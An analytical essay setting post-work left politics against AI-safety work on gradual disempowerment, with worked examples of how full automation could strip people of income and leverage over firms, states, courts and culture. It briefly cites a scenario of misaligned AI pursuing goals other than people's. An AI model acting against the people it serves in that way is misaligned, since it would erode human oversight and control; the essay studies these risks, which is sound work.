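# Post-work politics and AI disempowerment: would common ownership of automation keep people in power?

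## What do the two readings of full automation disagree about?

Full automation means that machines can do almost all paid work, including management and research, more cheaply than people. No country has reached it, but two bodies of writing deal with what it would mean for people who now live on wages.

The left-wing reading of full automation began in 2013, when Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published the manifesto of left accelerationism, the programme of taking over and speeding up capitalism's technology for post-capitalist ends. They and later writers argue that machines could free people from having to work for a living, provided society owned them. Post-work politics is the wider view that society should aim for this freedom rather than a job for everyone.

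Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm, have argued since 2025 that people keep influence over economies and states because both depend on people. They argue that full automation would end that dependence, whoever owned the automation. They call this gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any AI seizing power.

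Both groups expect wage labour to stop being the main source of income, and neither trusts the market to deal with the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, so by default money would stop flowing mainly to workers once AI replaced them. It adds that markets have no ethical limits of their own. *The Heart of the Problem Is Private Ownership* (2022), an article in the British left-wing magazine Tribune, does not discuss automation but gives the left's general premise. It claims that a society runs largely in the interest of those who own its productive wealth, and that there is nothing natural about a small elite owning it.

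### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 AI could do a minority of paid tasks, and its effect on employment was still modest. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attempt real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The best agent did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates to July. The projects leave out physical work and direct dealings with clients, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, so the result is weak evidence about whole jobs. The US labour share, the part of output paid to workers, fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest level since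 the official series began in 1947, according to *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. AI explains at most part of that fall, because the share has been declining for decades, which Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes to weaker unions and the move of factories abroad. Hiring data give more direct evidence of AI's effect. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that American firms one standard deviation more exposed to AI agents had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, with no significant drop for senior jobs. The study infers a firm's exposure from how its share price moves with the use of AI agents, so it does not count replaced workers.

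### Who gets the income

Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at about 60% for over a century, using a different series from the official one. Suppose an economy of 100 citizens has that labour share and produces 100 units a year. Wages total 60, and the owners of machines, buildings and land receive 40. Every citizen works and earns 0.6. Five citizens also own all the capital, so each of them receives another 8.

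Then automation takes wages to zero. For simplicity, output stays at 100 and nobody sets money aside to replace worn-out machines, so the owners receive the whole 100. In case A the five keep everything they had. In case B all 100 citizens own the capital equally through a public fund and draw equal dividends.

| | Before automation | Case A: five owners | Case B: equal ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
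| Total wages | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total income from ownership | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Income of each of the five original owners | 8.6 | 20 | 1 |
| Income of each of the other 95 citizens | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The 95 citizens without capital end up with nothing in case A, while in case B they receive two thirds more than they used to earn, without working. Even if automation doubled output, those 95 would still have nothing in case A, and each citizen in case B would receive 2.

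Case A is also what would happen if governments did nothing. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write the variance of incomes, a measure of how widely they spread, as a sum. Each kind of income contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of its share in total income, and further terms account for the tendency of people with high wages to hold more capital. In the example all wages are equal, so only capital income contributes. Five people receive twenty times the average capital income and 95 receive none, which gives a variance of 19. Before automation capital supplies 0.4 of all income, so the variance of total income is 0.4² × 19, or about 3. Afterwards capital supplies all income and the variance is 19, so inequality by this measure rises about sixfold without anyone buying or selling shares.

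Actual ownership is unequal enough for this to matter. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The scale runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at capital and its earnings would reduce inequality after full automation. They prefer universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in the capital stock, and a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Trammell similarly concludes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, unless the rich become far more philanthropic, a worldwide and steeply progressive tax on capital could be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme.

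So the left's interest in who owns the machines has respectable economics behind it. But Growiec and colleagues' conclusion applies only if AI remains aligned with human interests, which they assume without asking what would keep it aligned.

### What the owners could withhold

Ownership consists of income rights, the claim on what an asset earns, and control rights, the right to decide how it is used. An ordinary share carries some of both. Behar (2026), in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, an opinion piece about American shareholder rules, writes that shareholders get a vote on the board of directors, a right to information, and a right to raise concerns with management, as well as a return. The arithmetic of case B covers only income rights and assumes that the dividend is paid.

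Suppose that one year the managers of the public fund stop paying citizens, or keep paying but stop listening to what citizens want done with the machines. What citizens could do about it depends on their leverage, which is what a group can obtain because it can withhold something others need.

Before automation, workers could strike, and this power was worth far more than the 60 units they earned. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, every machine needs an operator, either a person or an AI system, and neither machines nor operators can easily make up for a lack of the other. If people are the only operators and all of them stop, output falls towards zero and the owners lose their 40 units as well. After full automation, AI systems operate the machines, and the managers lose nothing in a general strike. Other forms of pressure weaken too. Citizens no longer earn wages for a government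 to tax, and a boycott has little force when the money they would withhold comes from the fund itself. Citizens now depend on the managers instead. Kulveit and colleagues note that a state that distributes the wealth AI produces would gain economic leverage over its people.

Citizens who own the machines still seem to have some bargaining power, since production now depends on machines and they could legally withhold them. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to become the scarcest input of all. In practice, though, a worker can strike without asking anyone, while a citizen who owns a hundredth of the fund cannot switch off a hundredth of the machines. The managers, or somebody else whose orders the machines follow, would have to do it, and in this scenario the managers are the people the citizens want to discipline. The citizens' bargaining power therefore depends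 on their control rights.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks that ownership rights are already weak. Managers know their company from the inside and care about it more than investors who have spread their money over many companies, and investors can usually do little beyond stopping the worst abuses. Beren expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that are faster and better informed than the human owners. People might keep nominal ownership long after losing practical control.

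### Ownership or relevance

The post-work left holds that ownership decides whether automation frees people or impoverishes them. If a few people own the machines, workers lose their wages and get nothing to replace them, but under collective ownership, meaning ownership by society as a whole, the machines would give everyone an income and free time.

The safety researchers hold that human relevance determines whether people keep any say. By human relevance they mean that an economy, state or culture cannot run without people's work, taxes, service or consent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies have served human interests tolerably well only because of this dependence, and that changing who owns the automation would not restore it.

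Both sides could accept every number in the table. They disagree about the binding constraint, the shortage that has to be relieved before relieving any other makes much difference. The left thinks it is ownership. On this view, the 95 are poor because they own nothing, and owning their share would remove the main obstacle to a free life. The safety researchers think it is relevance. They expect dividends to relieve poverty but leave citizens with no way to insist on anything, including next year's dividend.

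Two terms from Kulveit and colleagues help to separate these harms. Relative disempowerment means that people lose influence while remaining well off, and absolute disempowerment means that they lose even the means to meet basic needs. They think relative disempowerment could happen in a prosperous economy where people live on capital income, redistribution or a basic income, which fairly describes case B if it goes well. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work), also accepts that a government with strong enough AI could end material want through a basic income, but it raises a different concern.

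The claim that citizens would have nothing left to withhold can be disputed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, replies to the disempowerment argument that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and it treats the remedy as political. On this view, the citizens of case B simply elect a government that replaces the managers.

Whether this reply works depends on why governments respect elections. If they do so because of law and conviction, the vote could survive full automation intact. Kulveit and colleagues stress a different reason, which is that governments need the willing cooperation of a great many people to keep order and collect taxes, and soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse an order. A government that wanted to ignore an election would need most of them on its side, but far fewer if AI did their jobs.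 Both reasons have surely played a part, but nobody has measured how much each matters, and the 60/40 example doesn't show this.

The difference also affects when people ought to act. If ownership is all that matters, a society could in principle share out the machines after automation, but if relevance matters too, it should do so beforehand. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, takes the second view. It accepts that governments will respond less to citizens whose support they no longer need, and concludes that they must pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after people. Workers in 2026 still have leverage because employers and treasuries cannot yet do without them. They could use it to obtain a share in the machines, but it is less clear what would protect that share once the leverage had gone.

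## Why did the post-work left expect automation to free people?

The post-work left bases its case for common ownership on the observation that machines reduce the labour needed to make each product. Karl Marx made that case in notes from 1858, and left-wing writers turned it into political programmes in 2013, 2015 and 2019. How well each programme answers the safety researchers depends on who would own the machines, who would decide what they make, and what would protect citizens if the decision-makers stopped serving them.

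### Marx's notes on machinery

Marx begins *The Fragment on Machines*, part of the *Grundrisse* notebooks he never published, by distinguishing tools from machines. A craftsman drives a tool with his own skill and strength, but a machine has skill and strength of its own, so the worker mostly watches it and prevents stoppages. Over time, society's accumulated knowledge passes into equipment that employers own, and workers experience it as a power that belongs to someone else.

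As automation advances, Marx argues, output depends less on the hours people work and more on the state of science. People step aside from production and become its "watchman and regulator". Employers still measure wealth in labour time, because in Marx's theory their profit comes from surplus labour, the hours a worker puts in beyond those needed to cover his own keep.

Suppose a worker spends twelve hours a day in a factory and produces enough to cover his living costs in six. New machines double his output per hour, so three hours now cover the same costs. If the day stays at twelve hours, the time he works for the employer's benefit grows from six hours to nine, and he gains nothing. If the workers set the hours, they could go home after six and still produce as much as they used to in twelve. Marx quotes an English pamphleteer of 1821 who called a nation truly wealthy when its people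 worked six hours a day instead of twelve.

Marx concluded that free time would replace labour time as the measure of wealth once workers took control of their own surplus labour. Employers unintentionally bring this change closer when they cut the labour in each product to raise profits. Marx thought people with more free time would develop their abilities and return to production as different and more capable workers, though he did not expect work to become play.

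The later programmes took from Marx the claim that machinery and capital are separate things. He writes that a machine stays useful after it stops being anyone's capital, and that capitalist ownership is not necessarily the best arrangement for using it.

Marx's workers also have leverage that full automation would take away. He observes that the more a business has invested in machinery, the more each stoppage costs its owner, because idle machines lose their usefulness without passing any value on to a product. He doesn't apply this to strikes, but it implies that a few watchmen could do great damage to the owner of a highly mechanised factory by walking out, provided that the factory cannot run without them. That condition always holds in the Fragment, because people remain as supervisors.

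Marxists disagree about how far to rely on these notes. Michael Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that they rest on a one-sided idea of crisis and on basic concepts that Marx had not yet worked out, and that Marx implicitly corrected them in *Capital*. His objection applies most to Marx's forecast that production for exchange would break down as labour time lost its importance. If Heinrich is right, nobody can count on automation to end capitalism by itself. Machines could still shorten the working day, since that idea depends on little more than the arithmetic above.

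### The manifesto of 2013

Williams and Srnicek thought technology was necessary for a better society, but they did not think it would suffice without political action either. They made this argument in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), which they published on the website Critical Legal Thinking when many governments were answering the financial crisis with spending cuts. They also complained that the left had lost any picture of the future and could only resist.

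Williams and Srnicek object to capitalism partly because they think it holds technology back. Companies fight over patents and keep releasing new versions of the same gadgets. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but work has spread into the rest of life instead. Williams and Srnicek therefore want the left to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and use them for common ends. They describe this infrastructure as a springboard and see no sense in smashing it.

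The word "accelerationism" already had a darker meaning. The philosopher Nick Land had welcomed the idea that capitalist speed alone would bring about a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, in which humans might be discarded for slowing the process down. Williams and Srnicek reply that Land confuses speed with acceleration. An economy can keep moving faster in a direction that nobody chose, and they want people to steer it. So in 2013 they had already considered an outcome close to the one the safety researchers now fear, and they attributed it to capitalism that nobody steers.

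Williams and Srnicek argue that steering requires a plan, and they think it naive to hope that people would improvise a new economy after a revolution. They want the left to learn economic modelling, network analysis and the use of large data sets. They cite two forerunners: Project Cybersyn, the computer network with which Chile's socialist government tried to coordinate industry in the early 1970s, and Soviet experiments with cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s. Both failed, which Williams and Srnicek blame on the political and technical limits of the time. They don't say which limits mattered, so the examples lend little support to the idea that a better-equipped attempt would succeed.

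A plan also needs people to carry it out, and here Williams and Srnicek break with the open assemblies that much of the left favoured after the financial crisis. They argue that secrecy, hierarchy and exclusion have their place in politics, and that democracy means collective self-mastery, whatever procedures a movement uses to achieve it. They want a legitimate central authority under collective control, alongside looser networks, because people could become slaves of a totalitarian state under the centre alone, or of an emergent order beyond anyone's control under the networks alone. They do not say how the collective would control the centre.

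### The four demands

In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams (2015) replaced these broad ambitions with four demands that a campaign could take up: full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. They expected the campaign to take decades.

Srnicek and Williams put full automation first because they think that without it, people in a society after capitalism would have to either work hard for plenty, as the Soviet Union expected, or live freely but in poverty. In their view, the market was automating too slowly. Fewer than a tenth of the American companies that could have benefited from industrial robots had installed them, and productivity growth had slowed worldwide, when replacing large numbers of workers with machines should have raised it. They think this is partly because digital investments take five to fifteen years to show up in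 productivity figures. They also blame low wages, which give firms little reason to buy machines. They therefore ask governments to raise minimum wages, subsidise automation and fund research into machines that replace workers instead of assisting them. Estimates at the time suggested that machines could take over between 47% and 80% of existing jobs, and Srnicek and Williams treated that range as a standard for judging their campaign, not as a forecast.

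A shorter working week would share out the work that remained after automation. They propose a three-day weekend with no loss of pay, which unions could demand in return for accepting automation. The working week fell from 60 hours in 1900 to just under 35 during the Great Depression, and they argue that such cuts often sustained employment through earlier waves of automation. Shorter hours would also make labour scarcer, which would strengthen workers' bargaining position and help them win further cuts.

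Basic income is the most politically important demand. Srnicek and Williams want it to be high enough to live on, to go to everybody without conditions, and to add to the welfare state instead of replacing it. They point out that most people can at best choose between jobs, and very few can choose not to have one. With a secure income, people could turn down work that paid badly or humiliated them, and strikers would not have to worry about lost pay. Unpaid carers, most of them women, would have money of their own, which would help them leave a bad relationship. In the interview *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left*, Srnicek (2018) recalled that liberals and the right each had a version of basic income, but nobody was making the Marxist case for it as a tool of the working class. Other writers on the left doubt that an income alone would give people this much power.

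The work ethic is the cultural obstacle. Srnicek and Williams argue that American plans for a guaranteed income failed in the 1970s mainly because they offended how people thought about work. Poor workers feared the stigma of welfare, and racial prejudice deepened the fear. People also still believe they must suffer for their pay, although only 13% of workers worldwide say they find their jobs engaging. Srnicek's *Towards a Post-Work World* (2017), a set of slides for a talk at the London School of Economics, renamed the fourth demand "an ethic of play", though Marx would presumably have disputed that label.

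The four demands are meant to reinforce one another. Suppose a cleaner costs an employer £10 an hour and a machine that does the same job costs £12, so the employer keeps the cleaner. If a basic income then means nobody will clean for less than £14, the employer buys the machine. The cleaner has lost a bad job but can still pay the rent. With less work left for people to do, a shorter week is easier to introduce, and each of these changes weakens the idea that people should have to work for a living.

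But automation removes some of the bargaining power that drives this cycle. The cleaner could push up her wage because her employer needed somebody to clean. Once a machine does the cleaning, her refusal to work no longer affects the employer. Srnicek and Williams claim that full unemployment would strengthen workers about as much as full employment, because both tighten the labour market. That is plausible while employers still want to hire, but if machines did almost all paid work more cheaply than people, there would hardly be a labour market left.

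The problem may have looked remote to them because they did not expect automation to go that far. They thought machines would struggle with creative work, very flexible work and work that depends on empathy or unspoken know-how, and they expected these barriers to hold for about two decades. They noted, however, that people had made similar claims about self-driving cars ten years earlier. They also thought people might prefer humans to do some care work. The technical barriers already look weaker than they did in 2015, since by mid-2026 the best AI agent matched paid professionals on about one in six remote freelance projects.

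### Bastani's cheap abundance

Aaron Bastani, a British writer and co-founder of the left-wing media organisation Novara Media, popularised the phrase "fully automated luxury communism" from 2014 and developed the idea in a 2019 book of that name. While Srnicek and Williams start from the shortage of decent jobs, Bastani starts from falling costs. Copying digital information costs almost nothing. He expects the same to become true of labour, as robots and software take over tasks, and of energy, because solar panels keep getting cheaper and sunlight is free. More speculatively, he extends the argument to minerals from asteroids, gene-based medicine and meat grown without animals.

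This argument rests on fairly conventional economics. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more unit. If a program costs £100 million to write and nothing to copy, competition among suppliers would drive its price to zero and nobody would recover that money. Firms therefore keep such goods scarce with patents, copyright or monopoly. Bastani takes this as a sign that capitalism cannot cope with abundance, and argues that society should share the goods freely.

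His argument works best for information. Every use of an AI system takes computer chips and electricity, and solar farms and robots cost a great deal to build up front. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to become the scarcest input after full automation, which would make them more valuable to own. Housing in popular cities may not get cheaper, because automation does not create land there. Some goods could be plentiful while others were very scarce, and whoever controlled the scarce ones would have a strong position.

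Bastani's first step is universal basic services, meaning free housing, transport, education, health care and access to information. He prefers these to a basic income because they take necessities out of the market instead of giving people money to buy them there. This step depends much less on future technology than the rest of the book, since some countries already provide several of these services free or nearly free.

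Bastani's route to common ownership is gradual and begins locally. Councils, hospitals and universities would spend their budgets with worker-owned firms nearby, along the lines of a scheme in Preston in northern England. Publicly minded regional banks would lend to such firms. National governments would stop outsourcing public services and use central banks to direct investment. He wants a popular movement to win the power for this through elections, and rejects the old idea of a small revolutionary party acting for everyone else.

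### Who would be in charge

In Marx's account, the workers would be the owners, and society's needs would determine how much necessary work they did. The Fragment describes no institution through which workers would own or decide anything, and no safeguard against a group seizing control in their name. These omissions are hardly surprising, since the Fragment comes from private notes on economics.

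Williams and Srnicek wrote the manifesto as a political programme, but it names no legal owner. Planners would make the decisions under a central authority that the collective is supposed to control. Two of the manifesto's medium-term goals, rebuilding the power of organised workers and bringing the media as close as possible to popular control, could help people expose and resist a bad planning authority. But the manifesto also defends secrecy, which would make exposure harder, and it does not explain who could dismiss the planners.

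The four demands of 2015 are compatible with private ownership. Firms could own the machines that governments subsidised, and a basic income would give people money but no control rights. Srnicek and Williams accept that the demands would end only neoliberalism, their term for the free-market order dominant since about 1980, and leave capitalism in place for the time being. Their longer-term strategy includes winning state power, controlling key sectors of the economy and designing important infrastructure.

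Telekommunisten's *Inventing the Present* (2016) criticises this order of events from the left. It argues that automation will make workers more precarious as long as capital monopolises it, and that capitalists will try only to deskill the workforce, not to eliminate it. Srnicek and Williams largely agree about precarity. They expect that under existing conditions the gains from automation would go to wealthy owners, and that a basic income introduced tomorrow would probably fall below the poverty line and subsidise companies. They propose shifting the balance of power first, by making post-work ideas common sense and building alliances around them. The safety researchers would dispute the deskilling claim, because they expect competition to push firms to replace people wherever they can.

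Srnicek and Williams rely on two things to protect a post-work settlement once it exists. First, a large part of the population would benefit from it and defend it. Second, infrastructure is hard to change after a society has built itself around it, as governments have discovered with fossil fuels, so a post-capitalist infrastructure would be equally hard to reverse.

Both protections assume that the threat comes from people who want to bring capitalism back. But the government in charge of automated production could keep the system and gradually cut the basic income. The many people who depend on that income would object, but under full automation a strike would no longer help them. The durable infrastructure would also work against them, because it would be as hard to take from a bad government as it had been to take from private owners. Srnicek and Williams recognize that technology can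 entrench power in this way, pointing out that global just-in-time supply chains are efficient and also very good at breaking unions.

Bastani's plan spreads power more widely than the others. Members of a cooperative own their firm and choose its managers, residents elect the council, and voters elect the national government, so if one body becomes corrupt, the others can keep working. This does protect people, but it was designed for firms that employ them. A cooperative's members have power in it partly because they do its work and know how it runs. If machines did all the work, the members would be many small shareholders, and Beren's argument about absent owners and well-informed managers would apply to them too. The elected government would then be the main safeguard, and it would need a reason to respect elections other than relying on its citizens' work.

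### Abundance without full automation

Aaron Benanav, a historian and social theorist, thinks this tradition is wrong to wait for automation to free people. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he blames weak demand for labour on slow economic growth, which he traces to overcapacity in world manufacturing. Too many producers compete for markets that expand too slowly, and no other sector has replaced manufacturing as an engine of growth. If robots had been destroying jobs on a large scale, output per worker would have risen quickly, and it has not. Srnicek and Williams had also noticed this and explained it by low wages and delays, but Benanav takes it as evidence against large-scale job losses to robots.

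Benanav's alternative defines abundance as a relationship between people in which nobody's livelihood is ever at stake in their dealings with others, whereas the automation writers treat it as a level of technology at which goods become nearly free. In his account, a society could achieve this by planning its necessary work cooperatively, sharing it out and guaranteeing everyone the basics. Machines would help make the work shorter and more pleasant, but people would not have to wait for them.

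Sharing work equally can free up only so much time. Suppose 100 adults need 2,000 hours of necessary work a week, and 50 of them now do all of it at 40 hours each. Shared equally, the work takes each adult 20 hours. To get to 10 hours, they need machines that do half of it. So the automation writers can accept Benanav's account and still argue that technology limits how much free time cooperation can provide. Srnicek and Williams would add that a society of equals still has to get somebody to do its most unpleasant jobs, and that the more pressure this takes, the less free the society is. Benanav can answer that people already do a great deal of tedious work for their families without wages or threats. Nobody knows whether that willingness would extend to a whole economy.

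His diagnosis also predates the current generation of AI. Slow productivity growth up to 2020 is good evidence that robots did not cause the weak labour markets of the preceding decades, but poor evidence about what AI agents will do. The argument about abundance does not depend on the diagnosis.

People in Benanav's society still do necessary work, which gives them leverage, though he did not design it for that purpose. If planners ignored them, nurses, builders and engineers could stop working, and the planners would have to give way. His is the only one of these programmes in which people stay relevant. But they stay relevant only as long as the society chooses to keep relying on them after machines become cheaper, and competition from rival firms and states would make that choice hard to sustain, even if the society planned its own economy.

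### Srnicek and Bastani on AI since 2025

Srnicek writes about advanced AI at length in *Silicon Empires: The Fight for the Future of AI* (2026). *AI interregnum* (2026), a review in Radical Philosophy, opens with a 2024 claim by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that AI built into personal computers would turn the world itself into a prompt, and remarks that this might sound dystopian. The presenters of Jacobin's interview *Silicon Empires w/ Nick Srnicek* (2026) introduce AI as central to an authoritarian tech oligarchy and to a global contest for economic and military dominance. This language is very different from that of the 2015 book in which Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to speed up automation with enthusiasm.

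Srnicek's position has changed mostly in emphasis. Extrapolate's undated podcast interview, *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, introduces him as arguing that the real story is who owns AI systems and how states choose to use them, not robots taking all the jobs. He and Williams had already warned in 2015 that the owners would pocket the gains. He also stayed with post-work politics, and wrote *After Work* with Helen Hester about the fight for free time. None of these introductions mentions him dropping any of the four demands, but they are the interviewers' words and do not show how he would answer the argument that owning AI would fail to keep people in power.

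The evidence on Bastani is thinner. IAI's *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI* favours keeping capitalism for as long as possible, but expects automation to dissolve it eventually into something more collective. It says Bastani sees the same endpoint but wants to go straight there. This is an opponent's summary of Bastani's 2019 programme, and it doesn't show whether he has since changed his mind.

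Srnicek's recent work creates a difficulty for his earlier programme. In *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, an interview with The Blockchain Socialist, he discusses why AI is consolidating the power of the big technology companies and why newer AI firms still depend on those companies' infrastructure. In 2013 he and Williams were confident that the left could reprogramme capitalism's platforms for its own ends. But if well-funded AI firms cannot end their dependence on the companies that own the infrastructure, a public body or workers' cooperative that took over one of those firms would be just as dependent. It would have to own the data centres as well, or accept their owners' terms.

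## How could people lose influence without any AI seizing power?

The post-work writers mostly worry about identifiable opponents, such as employers, monopolists and the owners of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without any opponent. A company replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper, a ministry does so because AI is faster, and a lonely man talks to a chatbot because it always answers. Even if each decision is legal and sensible, and every AI system does exactly what its operator asked, people could end up unable to steer the institutions they live in.

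The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this idea in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises the essay as showing how misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want, could lead humanity to go out "with a whimper". Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if nobody builds a misaligned system.

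### Deliberate and built-in influence

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, protest, go to court or buy one product instead of another. Kulveit and colleagues add that people also influence institutions without trying to, because institutions need human work and thought and so have to keep people alive, trained and reasonably willing to contribute.

Passengers deliberately influence a bus company by paying the fare or driving instead, and residents do so by electing the council that licenses it. The drivers influence it without trying. If shifts are so long that drivers fall asleep or quit, the buses stop. This gives the company a reason to keep shifts bearable even where no law or union requires it, and driverless buses would remove that reason.

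One bus company makes little difference, but Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when almost every employer and public body does the same. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately influence them and partly because they depend on people. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that dependence. People's deliberate influence then weakens too, because most of it relies on institutions needing people. Passengers pay fares out of their wages, for example, and a council's licence has little effect unless inspectors and police enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions that no longer need people drift towards whatever helps them grow, and that drift in one part of society speeds up drift in the others.

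Only the claim about why institutions serve people now can be tested against historical evidence. The rest of the argument is a forecast, because no society has run without its people's work.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss to be permanent, which is a much stronger claim than that it will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could destroy or ruin civilisation, counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country that loses its independence and wins it back a century later does not meet that definition, because it still had a way to recover. Whether a loss of influence to AI would be permanent depends on whether people could still notice it and undo it.

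### What people's money can direct

The imaginary economy of 100 citizens from the first section shows how people could lose influence without becoming poorer. Before automation, the 95 citizens without capital earned 57 of its 100 units. If everybody spends everything they earn, those 95 direct 57% of production, because companies make the shoes, flats and holidays they will pay for.

Suppose full automation then multiplies output by ten and ends wages, and the government pays each of the 95 the 0.6 units they used to earn. They can still buy what they bought before. But their combined 57 units are now less than 6% of an economy of 1,000, and the other 94% is spent on whatever owners, companies and governments want, which may be more data centres or a larger army.

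This is relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if the rest of the economy bid against the 95 for the things they need to live. Data centres and solar farms need land and electricity, as do farms and homes. If that demand made food and housing ten times as expensive, the same 57 units would buy only a tenth as much of them.

The figures are invented, but any fixed payment becomes a shrinking share of a growing economy. A dividend that rose with output would keep its share. Equal ownership through a public fund would therefore solve this part of the problem, although it would make citizens depend on the state for almost everything.

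People also direct the economy through the decisions they make at work, and dividends would not replace that influence. A loan officer helps decide which cafés open in a town, and a supermarket buyer decides which farms get contracts. AI could follow the bank's rules more accurately than the loan officer, but it would have no reason to stretch them for a café the officer thinks the street needs.

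### Taxes, police and courts

A government that wanted to ignore an election would need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and sometimes a few refusals are enough to stop it. In February 1917 soldiers in Petrograd mutinied rather than keep shooting at demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within days.

If AI companies paid most of the taxes and drones did most of the policing, people would have much less influence by refusing to pay taxes or do police work. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, Jedlička (2026) writes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

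People could lose influence in the courts without anyone intending it. Suppose companies use AI to write contracts a thousand pages long, and a justice ministry with a backlog uses AI to decide small claims. The rulings may well be quicker and fairer. But over the years, lawyers and judges stop learning the details, and the rules grow until only AI systems can read them all. A tenant who loses her case still has the right to appeal, but she can no longer find a person who can tell her whether the ruling was wrong.

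Petrograd is good evidence that rulers can fall when soldiers disobey, but not that rulers would do as they pleased if soldiers always obeyed, since law and their own convictions may also restrain them. The court example is conjecture, and a legislature could prevent it by limiting contract lengths or keeping human judges.

### What culture needs people for

Culture here includes beliefs, stories, customs and the habits people copy from one another. Until recently, only people made culture and passed it on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, particularly praises its point that cultural evolution has kept to forms that leave people economically productive, and therefore alive. A way of life that ruined its followers would also have ruined the economy that supported it.

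Suppose a video service discovers that one kind of story keeps viewers awake until four in the morning. In an economy that needs people to work, employers complain about tired staff, teachers complain about tired pupils, and politicians who want a productive workforce take an interest. After full automation, only people who cared about the viewers for their own sake would object. AI could also write the stories and choose who sees them, so the habit could spread with few people involved.

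The limit that Kulveit and colleagues describe was always loose. Heavy drinking has lasted for centuries in societies that needed sober workers. Automation might remove a weak protection, and others, such as parents' concern for their children, could largely replace it. Nobody has measured how much each one protects people, so the argument about culture is harder to test than the arguments about wages and armies.

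### How the losses could reinforce one another

Societies usually correct a fault in one institution by using another. Voters elect a government that regulates an abusive company, customers abandon a firm after newspapers expose it, and courts stop a minister who breaks the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, the state and culture to stop depending on people at about the same time, so none could reliably correct the others.

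They also expect each loss to cause further losses. Companies that earn most of the national income can fund lobbying and the media people follow. A government that depends on those companies' taxes has reason to write rules that favor them. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI may come to think further automation is natural and stop objecting to it. Each step gives the companies more income and influence to use in the next.

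Jedlička mainly criticises this account for including only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers, when people have repeatedly organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters bargained and went on strike over AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička expects societies to divide into blocs that live off AI and blocs that resist it, and he sees open conflict between them as a real possibility.

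He also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower people everywhere. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, while the Communist Party keeps tight control of China's economy. He expects these differences to lead to several outcomes, some of which could be reversed, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as global and permanent.

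The criticism seems right about the transition to full automation but much weaker about what happens once it arrives. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he offers his historical cases as aids to thinking rather than predictions. The screenwriters' strike had leverage because studios needed scripts from them. Under full automation, the same union would have no labour that studios needed. Organised resistance could therefore stop gradual disempowerment if it came early and won lasting protections, but early victories would not show that people could still resist later. Conflict could also make matters worse by giving governments a reason to automate their police.

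### *The Intelligence Curse*

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base a second version of the argument on the incentives of states and companies, which they call powerful actors. They argue that these actors care about ordinary people because people give them a return, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether they keep their power, through votes or credible threats.

If a government taxes wages at 30%, and spending one unit on schools raises workers' earnings by five units, it gets back 1.5 units in tax. Even a selfish government would therefore build the schools. After full automation, the same schools would raise nobody's wages, and the government would lose the unit it spent. Drago and Laine think the same reasoning explains why technology companies have given their staff free meals and done their laundry, and why those benefits would disappear. They named the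 intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant oil or minerals to have worse institutions and poorer citizens.

A common objection is that people will always want other people to do some jobs. One reply is that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but governments would have lost their economic reason to fund schools that employ human teachers, and parents without wages could not pay for them.

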